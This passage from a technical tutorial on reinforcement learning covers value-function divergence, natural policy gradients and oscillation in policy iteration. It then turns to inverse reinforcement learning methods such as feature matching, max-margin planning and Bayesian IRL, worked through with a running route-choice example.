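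Fitting both states by least squares multiplies the weight by 6γ/5 each time, so the weight still diverges if γ is above 5/6. *TD Convergence* (2023) studies a version in which the process can end whenever it is in state 2. Its equations imply that a 1/4 chance of ending is enough for the least-squares fit to converge for every γ below 1.

Whether the weight grows or shrinks also depends on how often each state is updated. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent that simply follows the chain updates state 2 many times for each update of state 1, and every update of state 2 shrinks the weight. With γ = 0.9 and small steps, the weight shrinks on average as long as state 1 gets less than a third of the updates.

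The failure requires an approximate value function, bootstrapping (updating one estimate from another), and off-policy data, in which the mix of states differs from what the evaluated policy would produce. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named this combination the deadly triad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Baird's six-state example from 1995, in which the weights grow in the same way, and notes that any two of the three are safe together. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, a famous early success, learned from its own games, so its data were on-policy.

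Large neural networks are less fragile than these examples suggest. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of deep Q-learning, which has all three ingredients, on 57 Atari games, and the value estimates did not grow without bound in any run. However, 61% of the runs with the simplest update produced values above 100, the maximum possible in these games, and estimates often passed a million before coming back down. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) warns of the same danger in reward inference, for a method that learns from an expert's recorded choices but bootstraps along a fixed reference action in each state.

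### Greedy improvement and Tetris

A second problem appeared even when the value estimates stayed finite. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the values of the current policy and switching to the policy that is greedy with respect to them. The switch never makes the policy worse when the values are exact, but it can when they are fitted.

Tetris became the standard test. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy treated it as a Markov decision process on a board 20 squares high and 10 wide, with a reward of 1 for each completed row. They used only two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes in it. Their hand-written scoring rule cleared 31 rows per game on average. Value iteration with a table over the two features cleared 32 when it learned from states visited in games played with that rule, and 11 when it learned from randomly generated walls.

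Dimitri Bertsekas and Sergey Ioffe (1996) used a larger set of features, 21 on this board: the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes. Greedy policy iteration with linear values then very quickly reached thousands of points, but afterwards got much worse for reasons nobody could explain.

In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues pointed out a weakness of greedy methods, which choose the action with the highest estimated value. An arbitrarily small change in an estimate can change which action is chosen, so tiny errors can cause large jumps in behaviour. Researchers had already shown that several standard methods may never settle on a policy, even on simple problems and with the best possible fit at every step. Sutton and colleagues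 proposed adjusting the policy directly and gradually.

### The policy gradient

Let the policy have adjustable parameters θ (theta), and let η (eta) be its average reward per step. The policy gradient ∇η is the list of rates at which η changes with each parameter. Following it uphill in small steps improves the policy until it reaches a local optimum. Sutton and colleagues proved that

```
∇η = Σ over s  d(s)  Σ over a  ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)
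```

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. In the average-reward setting, Q(s,a) is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the average. The theorem also has a discounted form. Changing the policy also changes d(s), but the gradient formula has no term for that change, so the agent can estimate the gradient from states it visits anyway.

The formula also gives the same result if we add any number b(s) to all the action values in a state, because it depends only on the differences between them. The probabilities of the actions always sum to 1, so their rates of change sum to 0 and b(s) cancels.

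The plain gradient depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose the driver's policy depends on a weighted sum of speed and safety, and speed is then recorded in units one tenth the size, which makes the speed feature ten times as large. The same policy now needs a speed parameter one tenth as large, but the gradient for that parameter is ten times as large. With the same step size, an update therefore changes the speed term by a hundred times as much as before. In *A Natural Policy Gradient*, Kakade (2001) removed this dependence on units by measuring a step by how much it changes behaviour.

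### The Fisher matrix

To measure a change in behaviour, we need to know how each parameter affects the probability of each action. The compatible features ψ (psi) provide this:

```
ψ(s,a) = ∇ log π(a|s)
F      = Σ over s  d(s)  Σ over a  π(a|s) ψ(s,a) ψ(s,a)ᵀ
natural policy gradient = F⁻¹ ∇η
```

A small change δ to the parameters changes the probability of action a in state s by a fraction of about ψ(s,a)·δ. The average square of these fractions is δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The plain gradient gives the largest improvement for a given change in the parameters, whereas the natural gradient does so for a given change in the action probabilities. Shun-ichi Amari had introduced natural gradients for other learning problems, and Kakade adapted them to policies by averaging the Fisher matrices of the individual states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Limiting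 the change in behaviour at each step later became the basis of trust-region methods and of the widely used algorithm PPO.

A log-linear policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)). Its compatible features are φ(s,a) minus the policy's average of φ in state s.

### Compatible function approximation

The gradient formula contains the true action values Q, which the agent does not know. Replacing them with fitted values normally biases the gradient. Sutton and colleagues found that the gradient remains exact if the fitted values are a weighted sum of the compatible features, ω·ψ(s,a), and the weights minimise the average squared error under the current policy.

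Konda and Tsitsiklis independently found a very similar result, which they presented at the same conference in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They call the policy the "actor" and the value function that guides its updates the "critic". Each component of the gradient is an inner product of Q with one compatible feature, so any part of Q orthogonal to all these features has no effect on the gradient. The critic therefore needs only as many weights as the actor has parameters, even with billions of states. Konda and Tsitsiklis also warned that the compatible features can shrink towards zero or become nearly redundant, which makes the fit unstable, and suggested giving the critic extra features in such cases.

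The compatible features average to zero in every state, so the fitted values do too. Sutton and colleagues therefore regarded the fit as an estimate of the advantages, not the action values. *Incremental Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* confirms this by showing that subtracting any baseline b(s) from Q leaves the best weights unchanged, and that the state value V(s) is the baseline that minimizes the remaining error.

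### Theorem 1: the weights are the natural gradient

Sutton and colleagues used the fitted values to compute the plain gradient. Kakade looked at the weights themselves and proved that they are the natural gradient. The proof takes four lines, in which every sum runs over states and actions:

```
Σ d(s) π(a|s) ψ(s,a) [ ψ(s,a)·ω − Q(s,a) ]  =  0
[ Σ d(s) π(a|s) ψ(s,a) ψ(s,a)ᵀ ] ω  =  Σ d(s) π(a|s) ψ(s,a) Q(s,a)
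F ω  =  ∇η
ω  =  F⁻¹ ∇η
```

The first line holds because the derivative of the squared error with respect to each weight is zero at the minimum. The second line moves the terms with Q to the right. The bracket on the left is F by definition. On the right, π(a|s)ψ(s,a) equals ∇π(a|s), because ψ(s,a) is ∇log π(a|s), which equals ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s). The right-hand side is therefore the policy gradient. The last line needs F to be invertible.

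The proof does not require Q to be linear in the compatible features. If the features describe Q badly, the fitted values will be poor, but the weights ω will still be the exact natural gradient. In practice, the theorem lets an agent find ω by regression and add a multiple of it to θ without computing or inverting F. One of the four algorithms in *Incremental Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* does this. The paper proves that all four converge, though possibly not to a local optimum of the reward, because the critic's state values are approximate.

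### The theorem on three routes

Suppose the driver chooses among A = (4,0), B = (0,4) and C = (3,3) with a log-linear policy whose two parameters both equal 0.347. Route C then scores 2.08 and the other two routes score 1.39 each. The difference is log 2, so the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Let the true reward weights be (1,0), so that only speed counts.

Subtracting the average feature vector, (2.5, 2.5), from each route's feature vector gives the compatible features. Subtracting the average reward, 2.5, from each route's reward gives the advantages.

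| Route | Probability | Compatible features | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | (1.5, −2.5) | 4 | 1.5 |
| B | 1/4 | (−2.5, 1.5) | 0 | −2.5 |
| C | 1/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 |

The upper left entry of the Fisher matrix is 1/4 × 1.5² + 1/4 × 2.5² + 1/2 × 0.5² = 2.25, and the other entries are computed the same way. The plain gradient is the sum of probability × compatible features × reward.

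```
F  = [  2.25  −1.75 ]        ∇η = ( 2.25, −1.75 )
     [ −1.75   2.25 ]        F⁻¹∇η = ( 1, 0 )
```

The plain gradient would lower the safety parameter almost as fast as it raises the speed parameter, even though the driver's reward does not penalize safety. This is because the current policy tends to choose either speed or safety rather than both, which makes some entries in F negative. The natural gradient corrects for this and recovers the reward weights exactly. The same matrix appears later in reward inference, where it measures how much observed choices reveal about the weights.

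This exact match requires a one-step problem, so that an action's value is just its reward, and a reward that is linear in the policy's features. The compatible features then reproduce the advantages exactly, with the reward weights as coefficients.

To extend the example over several steps, suppose route A wears out the car, so the driver loses 2 units of speed (after discounting) the next day, when there is no choice to make. The reward is still speed alone, but A's long-run value is now 2, and the natural gradient becomes (1.25, 0.75). Safety gets a positive weight because avoiding A leaves the driver with more speed the next day. A non-linear reward has a similar effect. If there is no wear but route C has a view worth 1, which neither feature measures, the natural gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Two weights can still fit the advantages exactly because there are only three routes. With more routes,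 the fit would generally be approximate, and its weights would depend on how often the current policy takes each route.

### The link to greedy improvement

Kakade's Theorem 2 shows that, for a log-linear policy, an infinitely long step along the natural gradient is one greedy step of policy iteration. After a step of size α, the score of each action is θ·φ + α ω·φ. As α grows, the second term dominates, and in the limit the policy chooses only the actions with the highest fitted value.

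The plain gradient lacks this property. For the driver from the previous section whose true weights are (1, 0.4), routes A, B and C are worth 4, 1.6 and 4.2. With the same starting policy, the natural gradient is (1, 0.4), and a very long step along it leads to C, the best route. The plain gradient is (1.55, −0.85), which gives A a score of 6.2 and C a score of 2.1, so a very long step leads to A. Route A is worth more than the current average of 3.5 but less than C. Kakade notes that the plain gradient guarantees only a better-than-average choice.

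Theorem 3 covers small steps and any smooth policy:

```
new π(a|s) = π(a|s) × [ 1 + α ω·ψ(s,a) ]  +  terms of order α²
```

The published statement leaves out the α in the bracket, but the proof includes it. Each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to its fitted advantage. For the driver who cares only about speed, a step of α = 0.1 should change the probabilities from (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to about (0.288, 0.188, 0.525). The exact probabilities are (0.287, 0.193, 0.520).

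A greedy step based on fitted values can make a policy worse. A short enough step along the natural gradient improves the policy whenever the gradient isn't zero, because F is positive definite and so the natural gradient points uphill. Kakade suggested a line search, which tries different step lengths in that direction, to guarantee improvement while keeping steps as close to greedy as possible.

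### Kakade's experiments

Kakade's smallest test was a linear-quadratic problem, in which an agent tries to hold a noisy system at zero. The next position is 0.7 times the current position plus the control signal and noise, and the cost is the squared position. The policy had two parameters, and Kakade rescaled each in turn by a factor of 10. The natural gradient reached a 20-step cost of about 22 roughly a thousand times faster than the plain gradient did. Noise alone adds about 1 to the cost at each step, so 22 is close to the best possible.

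The natural-gradient runs still differed slightly when the units changed. Kakade attributed the difference to the weighting of states by how often the policy visits them. This explanation seems wrong, because the changes in F and ∇η from rescaling a parameter cancel exactly, whatever the state weights. A more likely cause is that he added about 0.001 to each diagonal entry of F to keep it invertible and did not adjust this amount when the units changed.

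The second test has two states, i and j. The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in i, 2 for staying in j and 0 for moving between them, so the best policy is to go to j and stay there. At the start, the agent spends 80% of its time in i. In both states, staying looks better than moving under the current policy. The plain gradient weights each state's update by the time the agent spends there, so the agent learns to stay in i much faster than it learns to stay in j. It then visits j even less, which further slows learning there. The share of time in j fell from 0.2 to as little as one in ten million, and the average reward stayed at 1 for a very long time.

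The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster. For a policy with a separate parameter for each state and action, the gradient and the Fisher matrix both contain the factor d(s). Inverting the matrix cancels this factor, so learning proceeds at an even rate across states. The plain gradient raised the reward faster at the beginning, before it got stuck. Kakade computed exact gradients in this test. A learner that estimated them from samples would have done even worse with the plain gradient, since it would almost never have visited j.

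For Tetris, Kakade used a log-linear policy with the features of Bertsekas and Ioffe. The greedy method again improved quickly and then collapsed. The plain gradient did very badly, even when Kakade tried conjugate gradients, annealing, variance reduction and second derivatives. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly than the greedy method but did not collapse. On a board only 10 rows high, the plain gradient eventually matched the natural gradient but took far more iterations.

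Kakade cautioned that the Fisher matrix does not approach the matrix of second derivatives of the average reward, so other methods, such as conjugate gradients, may converge faster near an optimum. He thought this might matter little, because little reward is left to gain there. He also reported that the Tetris results improved when he more carefully controlled the small term added to the Fisher matrix.

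### Why greedy methods oscillate

Wagner's *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (2011) uses Theorem 2 to explain why greedy methods can cycle forever. With exact values in a fully observed problem, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With approximations, the best policy that the features can express may be stochastic. A log-linear policy is stochastic when its parameters are finite and becomes deterministic only as they go to infinity. A greedy step is an infinitely long step along the natural gradient, so it overshoots a stochastic optimum, and the next step jumps back over it.

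Wagner used a problem in 2013 that can be worked by hand. An agent passes two junctions that look identical, so it must turn left with the same probability p at both. Turning right at the first junction ends the trip with no reward. Turning left and then right earns 1, and turning left twice earns 1/4. The average reward is p(1 − p) + p²/4, which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 1/3.

Suppose the agent always turns left, apart from rare experiments. Left is then worth 1/4. Right is worth 0 at the first junction and 1 at the second, or 1/2 on average, so a greedy agent switches to always turning right. It now earns nothing, and finds by experimenting that turning left at the first junction is worth 1, because a right turn follows. It then switches back to left, and the cycle repeats. An agent that takes short steps along the natural gradient instead settles at p = 2/3.

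A common remedy is to make greedy choices softer, with probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ is called the temperature. In *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic* (2013), Wagner showed that soft-greedy methods and the natural gradient belong to one family:

```
new θ = θ + α ω − κ θ,      with τ = κ/α
```

When κ (kappa) is 1, the old parameters drop out of the update, so the policy depends only on the latest fitted values, as in soft-greedy policy iteration. As κ approaches 0, the rule becomes the natural gradient. A low temperature corresponds to a long step, which explains why low temperatures can cause oscillation.

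Wagner also proved that, with an unbiased value estimate, soft-greedy methods can settle at an optimum only if it is to choose completely at random. The parameters stop changing only when αω = κθ. At an optimum the natural gradient ω is zero, so θ must be zero too, which makes every action equally likely. At the two junctions, a soft-greedy agent with τ = 1 can settle only on a policy that turns left about 53% of the time, well short of the optimal 67%. Lowering the temperature moves this point closer to the optimum but can bring the oscillation back. Lowering κ along with the temperature avoids both problems.

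### The Tetris record

Wagner concluded from his 2011 experiments that numerical instability, perhaps combined with too little exploration, probably explains both the greedy method's collapse at Tetris and the early stagnation of the other methods. The literature had attributed the collapse to oscillation. Wagner did see signs of the structure that causes oscillation, but with suitable settings the oscillations mostly died out. In all the algorithms, however, the matrices in the least-squares fits quickly became ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the data could cause huge errors in the weights. The condition number, which limits how much such errors can grow, was typically above a billion by the time learning stalled. The problem was worst with the compatible features, as Konda and Tsitsiklis had feared, and with discount factors close to 1.

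This fits the sensitivity that Kakade noticed, because adding a small number to the diagonal of F is a standard way to improve its conditioning. It also fits the later scores that Wagner collected or obtained himself, all of which used Bertsekas and Ioffe's features.

| Method | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Greedy policy iteration, Kakade's natural gradient and similar methods | 5,000 |
| Approximate dynamic programming with a much lower discount factor (2008) | 20,000 |
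| Wagner's soft-greedy iteration, fitted to the raw features | 50,000, reached in two iterations but not held |
| Cross-entropy method | 300,000 to 900,000 |

The cross-entropy method searches for weights without estimating values. It tries many random weight vectors, keeps the ones that score best, and draws the next batch from around them. It scored at least 60 times higher than the early value-based methods, so weighted sums of these 21 features could already describe very good players, but the value-based methods had failed to find the weights.

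## Matching feature totals, 2004 to 2008

Ng and Russell's methods can return a reward that explains every demonstration but still leads to bad choices when the environment changes, for example when a new road opens. Abbeel and Ng instead looked for a policy that earns about as much as the expert demonstrator's policy under the expert's unknown reward. A policy does this if its feature expectations are nearly the same as those of the expert's policy.

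### Why matching is enough

Suppose the apprentice's policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, and the absolute values of the true weights w sum to at most 1. Then

```
| w·μ(π) − w·μ_E |  =  | w·(μ(π) − μ_E) |
                    ≤  ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂
                    ≤  1 × ε
```

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The third holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of its entries' absolute values. The condition on π does not depend on w, so the bound holds for every linear reward of this size, and there is no need to find the true one.

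Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the worst reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, so the bound on the loss can be tightened to that one mismatch. If each of 64 feature totals is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.8 but the loss is at most 0.1.

The driver took route C before route D opened, and the weights inferred from that choice, (1, 1), led to D. An apprentice that matches C's feature totals of (3, 3) stays on C and so does as well as the driver, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng's method provides this guarantee but gives up Ng and Russell's transferable reward, so if C closes, the apprentice has no reliable weights for planning another route.

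*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) still uses this argument. It assumes that natural-language critiques of two actions differ whenever the actions' relevant features differ. A small gap between critiques then implies a small gap between features.

### The max-margin algorithm

Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, Abbeel and Ng's first algorithm adds one rival policy per round, but it chooses the weights differently. In each round it finds the weights w, of length at most 1, that maximize the margin t between the expert's value and the best rival's. If t is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the best policy for the reward w·φ to the rivals.

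The limit applies to the length of w, not to each weight separately, so finding the weights is a quadratic programme, the same one a support vector machine solves. The expert's totals are one point and the rivals' totals are a set of points. The vector w is perpendicular to the plane that separates the expert's point from the rivals' points with the widest margin, and t is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of rivals.

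Suppose the driver takes C nine days out of ten and A on the tenth, so the average feature totals are (3.1, 2.7). Suppose also that the first rival is A.

| Round | Rivals | Direction of w | Margin t | Best route under w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−1, 3) | 2.85 | B |
| 2 | A, B | (1, 1) | 1.27 | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | none separates them | 0 | stop |

A second quadratic programme then finds the mixture of rivals closest to the expert. In this example, the mixture is C with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1, so the apprentice copies the driver's lapses too. The designer can instead inspect the rivals and pick one. For any true weights within the limit, at least one rival earns within ε of what the expert earns, and with k features the designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 of them.

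An apprentice can match an expert's feature totals without behaving like the expert. If the expert always took a moderate route with totals of (2, 2), the apprentice could match those totals on average by tossing a coin between A and B, and would never drive moderately. When several mixtures have the same totals, the algorithm has no principled way to choose among them. Maximum-entropy methods provided a way to do so in 2008.

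### The projection variant

The second algorithm needs no quadratic programme during the loop. It keeps a single mixture and uses the expert's totals minus the mixture's as the weights. It computes the best policy for those weights, then moves the mixture's totals along the line towards that policy's totals, stopping at the point closest to the expert's.

In the example, the projection version's distance to the expert falls from 2.85 to 1.27, 0.25 and 0.14 in three rounds. The max-margin version reached zero after finding C, but the projection version still gives some weight to route B from the first round, which the driver never takes, and can reduce that weight only by adding more of the other routes.

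*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) recognised this as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a function over a convex set. The paper added "away steps", which take weight directly off a bad policy such as B. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², at a rate that depends on the shape of the set of achievable totals. Away steps were clearly faster in the paper's tests on a small grid and a driving simulator.

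### Rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop. While the distance to the expert is above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1−γ)²ε²). The distance starts at no more than √k/(1−γ), because every feature lies between 0 and 1. This limits the number of rounds, and a standard bound on sampling error gives a sufficient number of demonstrations for success with probability 1 − δ:

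```
rounds:          on the order of  k / ((1−γ)ε)² × log( k / ((1−γ)ε) )
demonstrations:  2k / ((1−γ)ε)² × log( 2k/δ )
```

With γ = 0.99, no policy's value can exceed 100. For 64 features and ε = 5, the proof gives an upper bound of about 260,000 rounds if the expert's totals are known exactly. About 402,000 demonstrations suffice to estimate those totals well enough with 95% probability.

These are worst-case figures, and much smaller numbers worked in practice. In tests on 9-by-9 grids, Brown and Niekum found that even a tightened version of the demonstration bound needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the limit on loss that their own method gave after one. Their method samples rewards that make the demonstration likely and reports a limit that, with high confidence, holds for at least 95% of such rewards. This guarantee is weaker because it relies on a model of the demonstrator's mistakes.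 The limit held in 98% of trials.

### Nearly linear rewards and missing features

Suppose the true reward differs from a linear one by a residual of at most r in any state. Over a whole run, these residuals add up to at most r/(1−γ). They can raise the expert's total and lower the apprentice's, so the guarantee worsens by at most 2r/(1−γ). Abbeel and Ng say the guarantee degrades gracefully, by an amount on the order of the largest residual. With γ = 0.99, a largest residual of 0.01 worsens the guarantee by at most 2 out of 100.

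A missing feature can make the residual much larger. Suppose the apprentice can measure speed but not safety, and the driver always takes C, with a speed of 3. If the apprentice takes A three days out of four and B on the fourth, it matches the driver's average speed exactly. But its average safety is 1 instead of 3, so with weights of 0.5 on each feature, its average reward is 2 instead of 3.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measured this danger. They scale the true weights to length 1 and define the teaching risk as the length of the part that the learner's features cannot express. Then

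```
loss  <  ε/σ  +  teaching risk × largest distance between any two policies' totals
```

where ε is the mismatch in the features the learner has and σ corrects for their scale. Better matching shrinks only the first term.

In their example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner has a feature only for the middle cell. The expert goes right and alternates between the last two cells. A learner that goes left and alternates between the first two passes through the middle equally often, so it matches the expert's feature total but earns the negative of the expert's reward. The teaching risk is 1, the highest possible. A teacher would get a better worst-case result by demonstrating a mediocre policy that alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*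 (2024) notes that, without privileged information, designers generally cannot ensure that the features suffice.

Important features that are rarely active cause a milder problem. Brown and Niekum compared three driving policies with one demonstration in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car. A careful policy that preferred the right lane had no collisions, but its largest feature mismatch was 5.51. A policy that ignored other cars averaged 13.65 collisions, with a largest mismatch of 1.93, and one that aimed at cars averaged 42.75 collisions, with a largest mismatch of 4.11. The careful policy ranked worst by this measure because lane features are active at every step and collisions are not.

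### Abbeel and Ng's experiments

The first test was a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region. Each region had a 90% chance of having no reward and otherwise got a random positive weight. Moves failed 30% of the time and went in a random direction. When the expert's feature totals were known exactly, the projection version converged slightly faster than the max-margin version.

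Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations and compared their method with three ways of copying actions. The first copied the expert's action in every square the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule throughout each region. One chose each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always chose the expert's most common action. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first copying method needed. The regional rules never reached that performance, because one rule per region cannot represent the expert's policy. Feature matching needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had a non-zero reward.

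Feature matching had two advantages in the comparison. It planned with an exact model of the grid, which the copying methods did not use. It was also scored on the best policy it returned, and picking that policy requires the true reward.

The second test was a highway simulator in which the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars. It can steer to any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the authors demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection.

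| Style | Collision feature, expert | Collision feature, apprentice | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

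The apprentice reproduced every style in a recognisable form. The learned weights also make sense, although the theory does not guarantee this. They penalise collisions for the two careful styles, reward them for the two aggressive ones and almost ignore them for the last. Some matches were loose. For example, the nasty expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the apprentice spent 32%. The test had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure how much reward the apprentice lost through such differences.

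### A game against the worst reward

The guarantee works in both directions, so an apprentice that matches a bad expert does almost exactly as badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided this by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, for instance that speed is good and collisions are bad. With the bad features reversed, all the weights are non-negative, and they sum to 1. The apprentice then plays a game against an opponent who chooses the weights:

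```
v* = max over policies  min over weights  [ w·μ(policy) − w·μ_E ]
```

The value v* is never negative, because the apprentice can always do as well as the expert by copying. It is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature. Suppose the expert tosses a coin between A and B, for average totals of (2, 2). An apprentice that matches these totals does no better, whereas one that solves the game chooses C, which is better by 1 under any allowed weights. But v* is 0 for the driver who takes A one day in ten, since no policy improves on (3.1, 2.7) in both features. Taking A on those days could be a lapse, but it could equally be the choice of someone who values speed three times as much as safety.

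If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, the list must include both the feature and its negative. When every feature appears in both forms, the opponent can penalise any departure from the expert's totals, so v* is 0 and the apprentice goes back to matching those totals.

Syed and Schapire solved the game with multiplicative weights. Every feature starts with equal weight. In each round the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. At the end, it picks one of the computed policies at random to follow throughout. For the 64-feature example, their theorem requires about 67,000 rounds and 56,500 demonstrations, even with estimated totals. With 100 times as many features, it requires 142,000 rounds, compared with 38 million in Abbeel and Ng's proof. Syed and Schapire believed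 their lower demonstration count also applies to the projection algorithm.

They tested both algorithms in a similar driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while the game-playing apprentice drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The game-playing apprentice learned from this expert to drive at medium speed with no collisions. It drove the same way without an expert, when it maximised its worst feature total. The good result with the bad expert therefore came from the signs of the features, and the demonstration contributed little.

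### One linear programme

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with a single optimisation. Its unknowns x(s,a) are the apprentice's discounted visit counts for each state-action pair. With features of states and actions, the problem is:

```
maximise    B
subject to  B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) − expert's total for feature i          for every feature i
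            Σ over a  x(s,a) = P(start in s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)   for every state s
            x(s,a) ≥ 0
```

The middle line requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a in that state, so the result is an ordinary policy, with no random choice among policies at the start. Averaging the visit counts of any mixture of policies and then doing the same division gives an ordinary policy with the same feature totals as the mixture.

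On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear programme took 11 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, while the fastest version of the earlier algorithm took 1,128 seconds. The linear programme did worse when the expert was poor. One expert in the driving test always drove at top speed, so no policy could beat it on speed, and B could not exceed 0. In that case the programme accepts any policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other two features, even if another such policy would avoid many more collisions. Averaged over 10,000 random weightings, the programme's policy scored 8.84, the multiplicative-weights policy 9.83 and the expert 8.25. The two methods have the same proven guarantee, and Syed and colleagues left the reason for the difference in their results as an open question.

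### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, returned to learning a reward that works on new maps. They wanted robots to plan routes across open country, where an engineer can easily draw a good path but has trouble setting the cost of grass, slopes and trees. Their training data are paths drawn on one or more maps. On each map i, the demonstrated path should beat every alternative y, and by more if y is a worse imitation:

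```
minimise    ½‖w‖² + penalty × Σ slackᵢ
subject to  w·μ(demonstrationᵢ) + slackᵢ ≥ w·μ(y) + Lossᵢ(y)     for every alternative y
```

The loss can be the number of places on the planned path that the demonstrator did not visit. Slack allows for imperfect demonstrations. Zero weights give the demonstration no margin, so they incur the full penalty.

The weights depend on the choice of loss. If the driver takes C, and A and B each have a loss of 1, the method returns (0.5, 0.5), which again would send the driver with true weights (1, 0.4) along route D. If the losses are 0.2 for A and 2.6 for B, it returns (1, 0.4) exactly. But these losses are the true differences in value, which the designer doesn't know, and overlap with the demonstrated path is only a rough substitute for them.

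To avoid listing every alternative, Ratliff and colleagues add the loss to the current reward, which temporarily raises the score of bad imitations, and run a fast planner such as the search algorithm A*. They then shift the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path, and repeat.

Using features from a satellite image, the planner learned from a single example path to follow roads in a region it had not trained on, and from a different example to stay hidden among trees. In a second test, on laser scans taken from a helicopter, the learned paths kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the next move directly was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor paths. Even at 85%, the chance of getting 20 moves in a row right is 4% if errors are independent. Costs fitted to hand-labelled regions also gave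 worse paths than costs learned from demonstrations, although the labels contained more information.

Training takes little computation because the planner returns a single best path. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a trade-off between deterministic planners of this kind, which need less computation, and policies that choose routes at random with suitable probabilities, which are more robust.

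## Maximum entropy and dynamic discrete choice, 2007 to 2026

Margin methods can fail when a person makes different choices on different days. There may be no weights except (0, 0) that make all the choices optimal, as with the driver who occasionally strayed from C.

Slack does not solve the problem. Suppose the driver makes four trips, taking A once, B once and C twice. Suppose also that maximum margin planning treats each trip as a separate demonstration, with a loss of 1 for any wrong route. Swapping speed and safety leaves the data unchanged, so the two weights must be equal. As both rise from 0 to a small value x, the slack falls by 2x on each C trip and rises by 2x on each A or B trip. Total slack stays the same, and the method also penalizes large weights, so it returns (0, 0) however heavily it penalizes slack. These weights score all three routes equally, even though the driver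 took C twice as often as either A or B.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that margin methods often have this problem, because demonstrators make mistakes and a planner's model omits some of what the demonstrators care about. The remedy is to model the probability of each choice instead of identifying the best one.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

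Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that better actions are exponentially more likely:

```
P(a|s)  is proportional to  exp( α Q*(s,a) )
```

Q* is the value of an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and α is the observer's confidence in the agent. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when α is large it almost always takes the best action. At α = 1, the driver with weights (1, 0.4) makes the small mistake, A, about 82% as often as it takes C, and the large mistake, B, 7% as often.

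The observer multiplies a prior, which is a probability distribution over rewards, by the probability of the observed choices under each reward. The result is the posterior, which shows how plausible each reward is given the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward when the policy is optimal and fully known and the prior is Laplacian, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The logarithm of that prior is a negative multiple of the sum of absolute rewards, which is Ng and Russell's L1 penalty.

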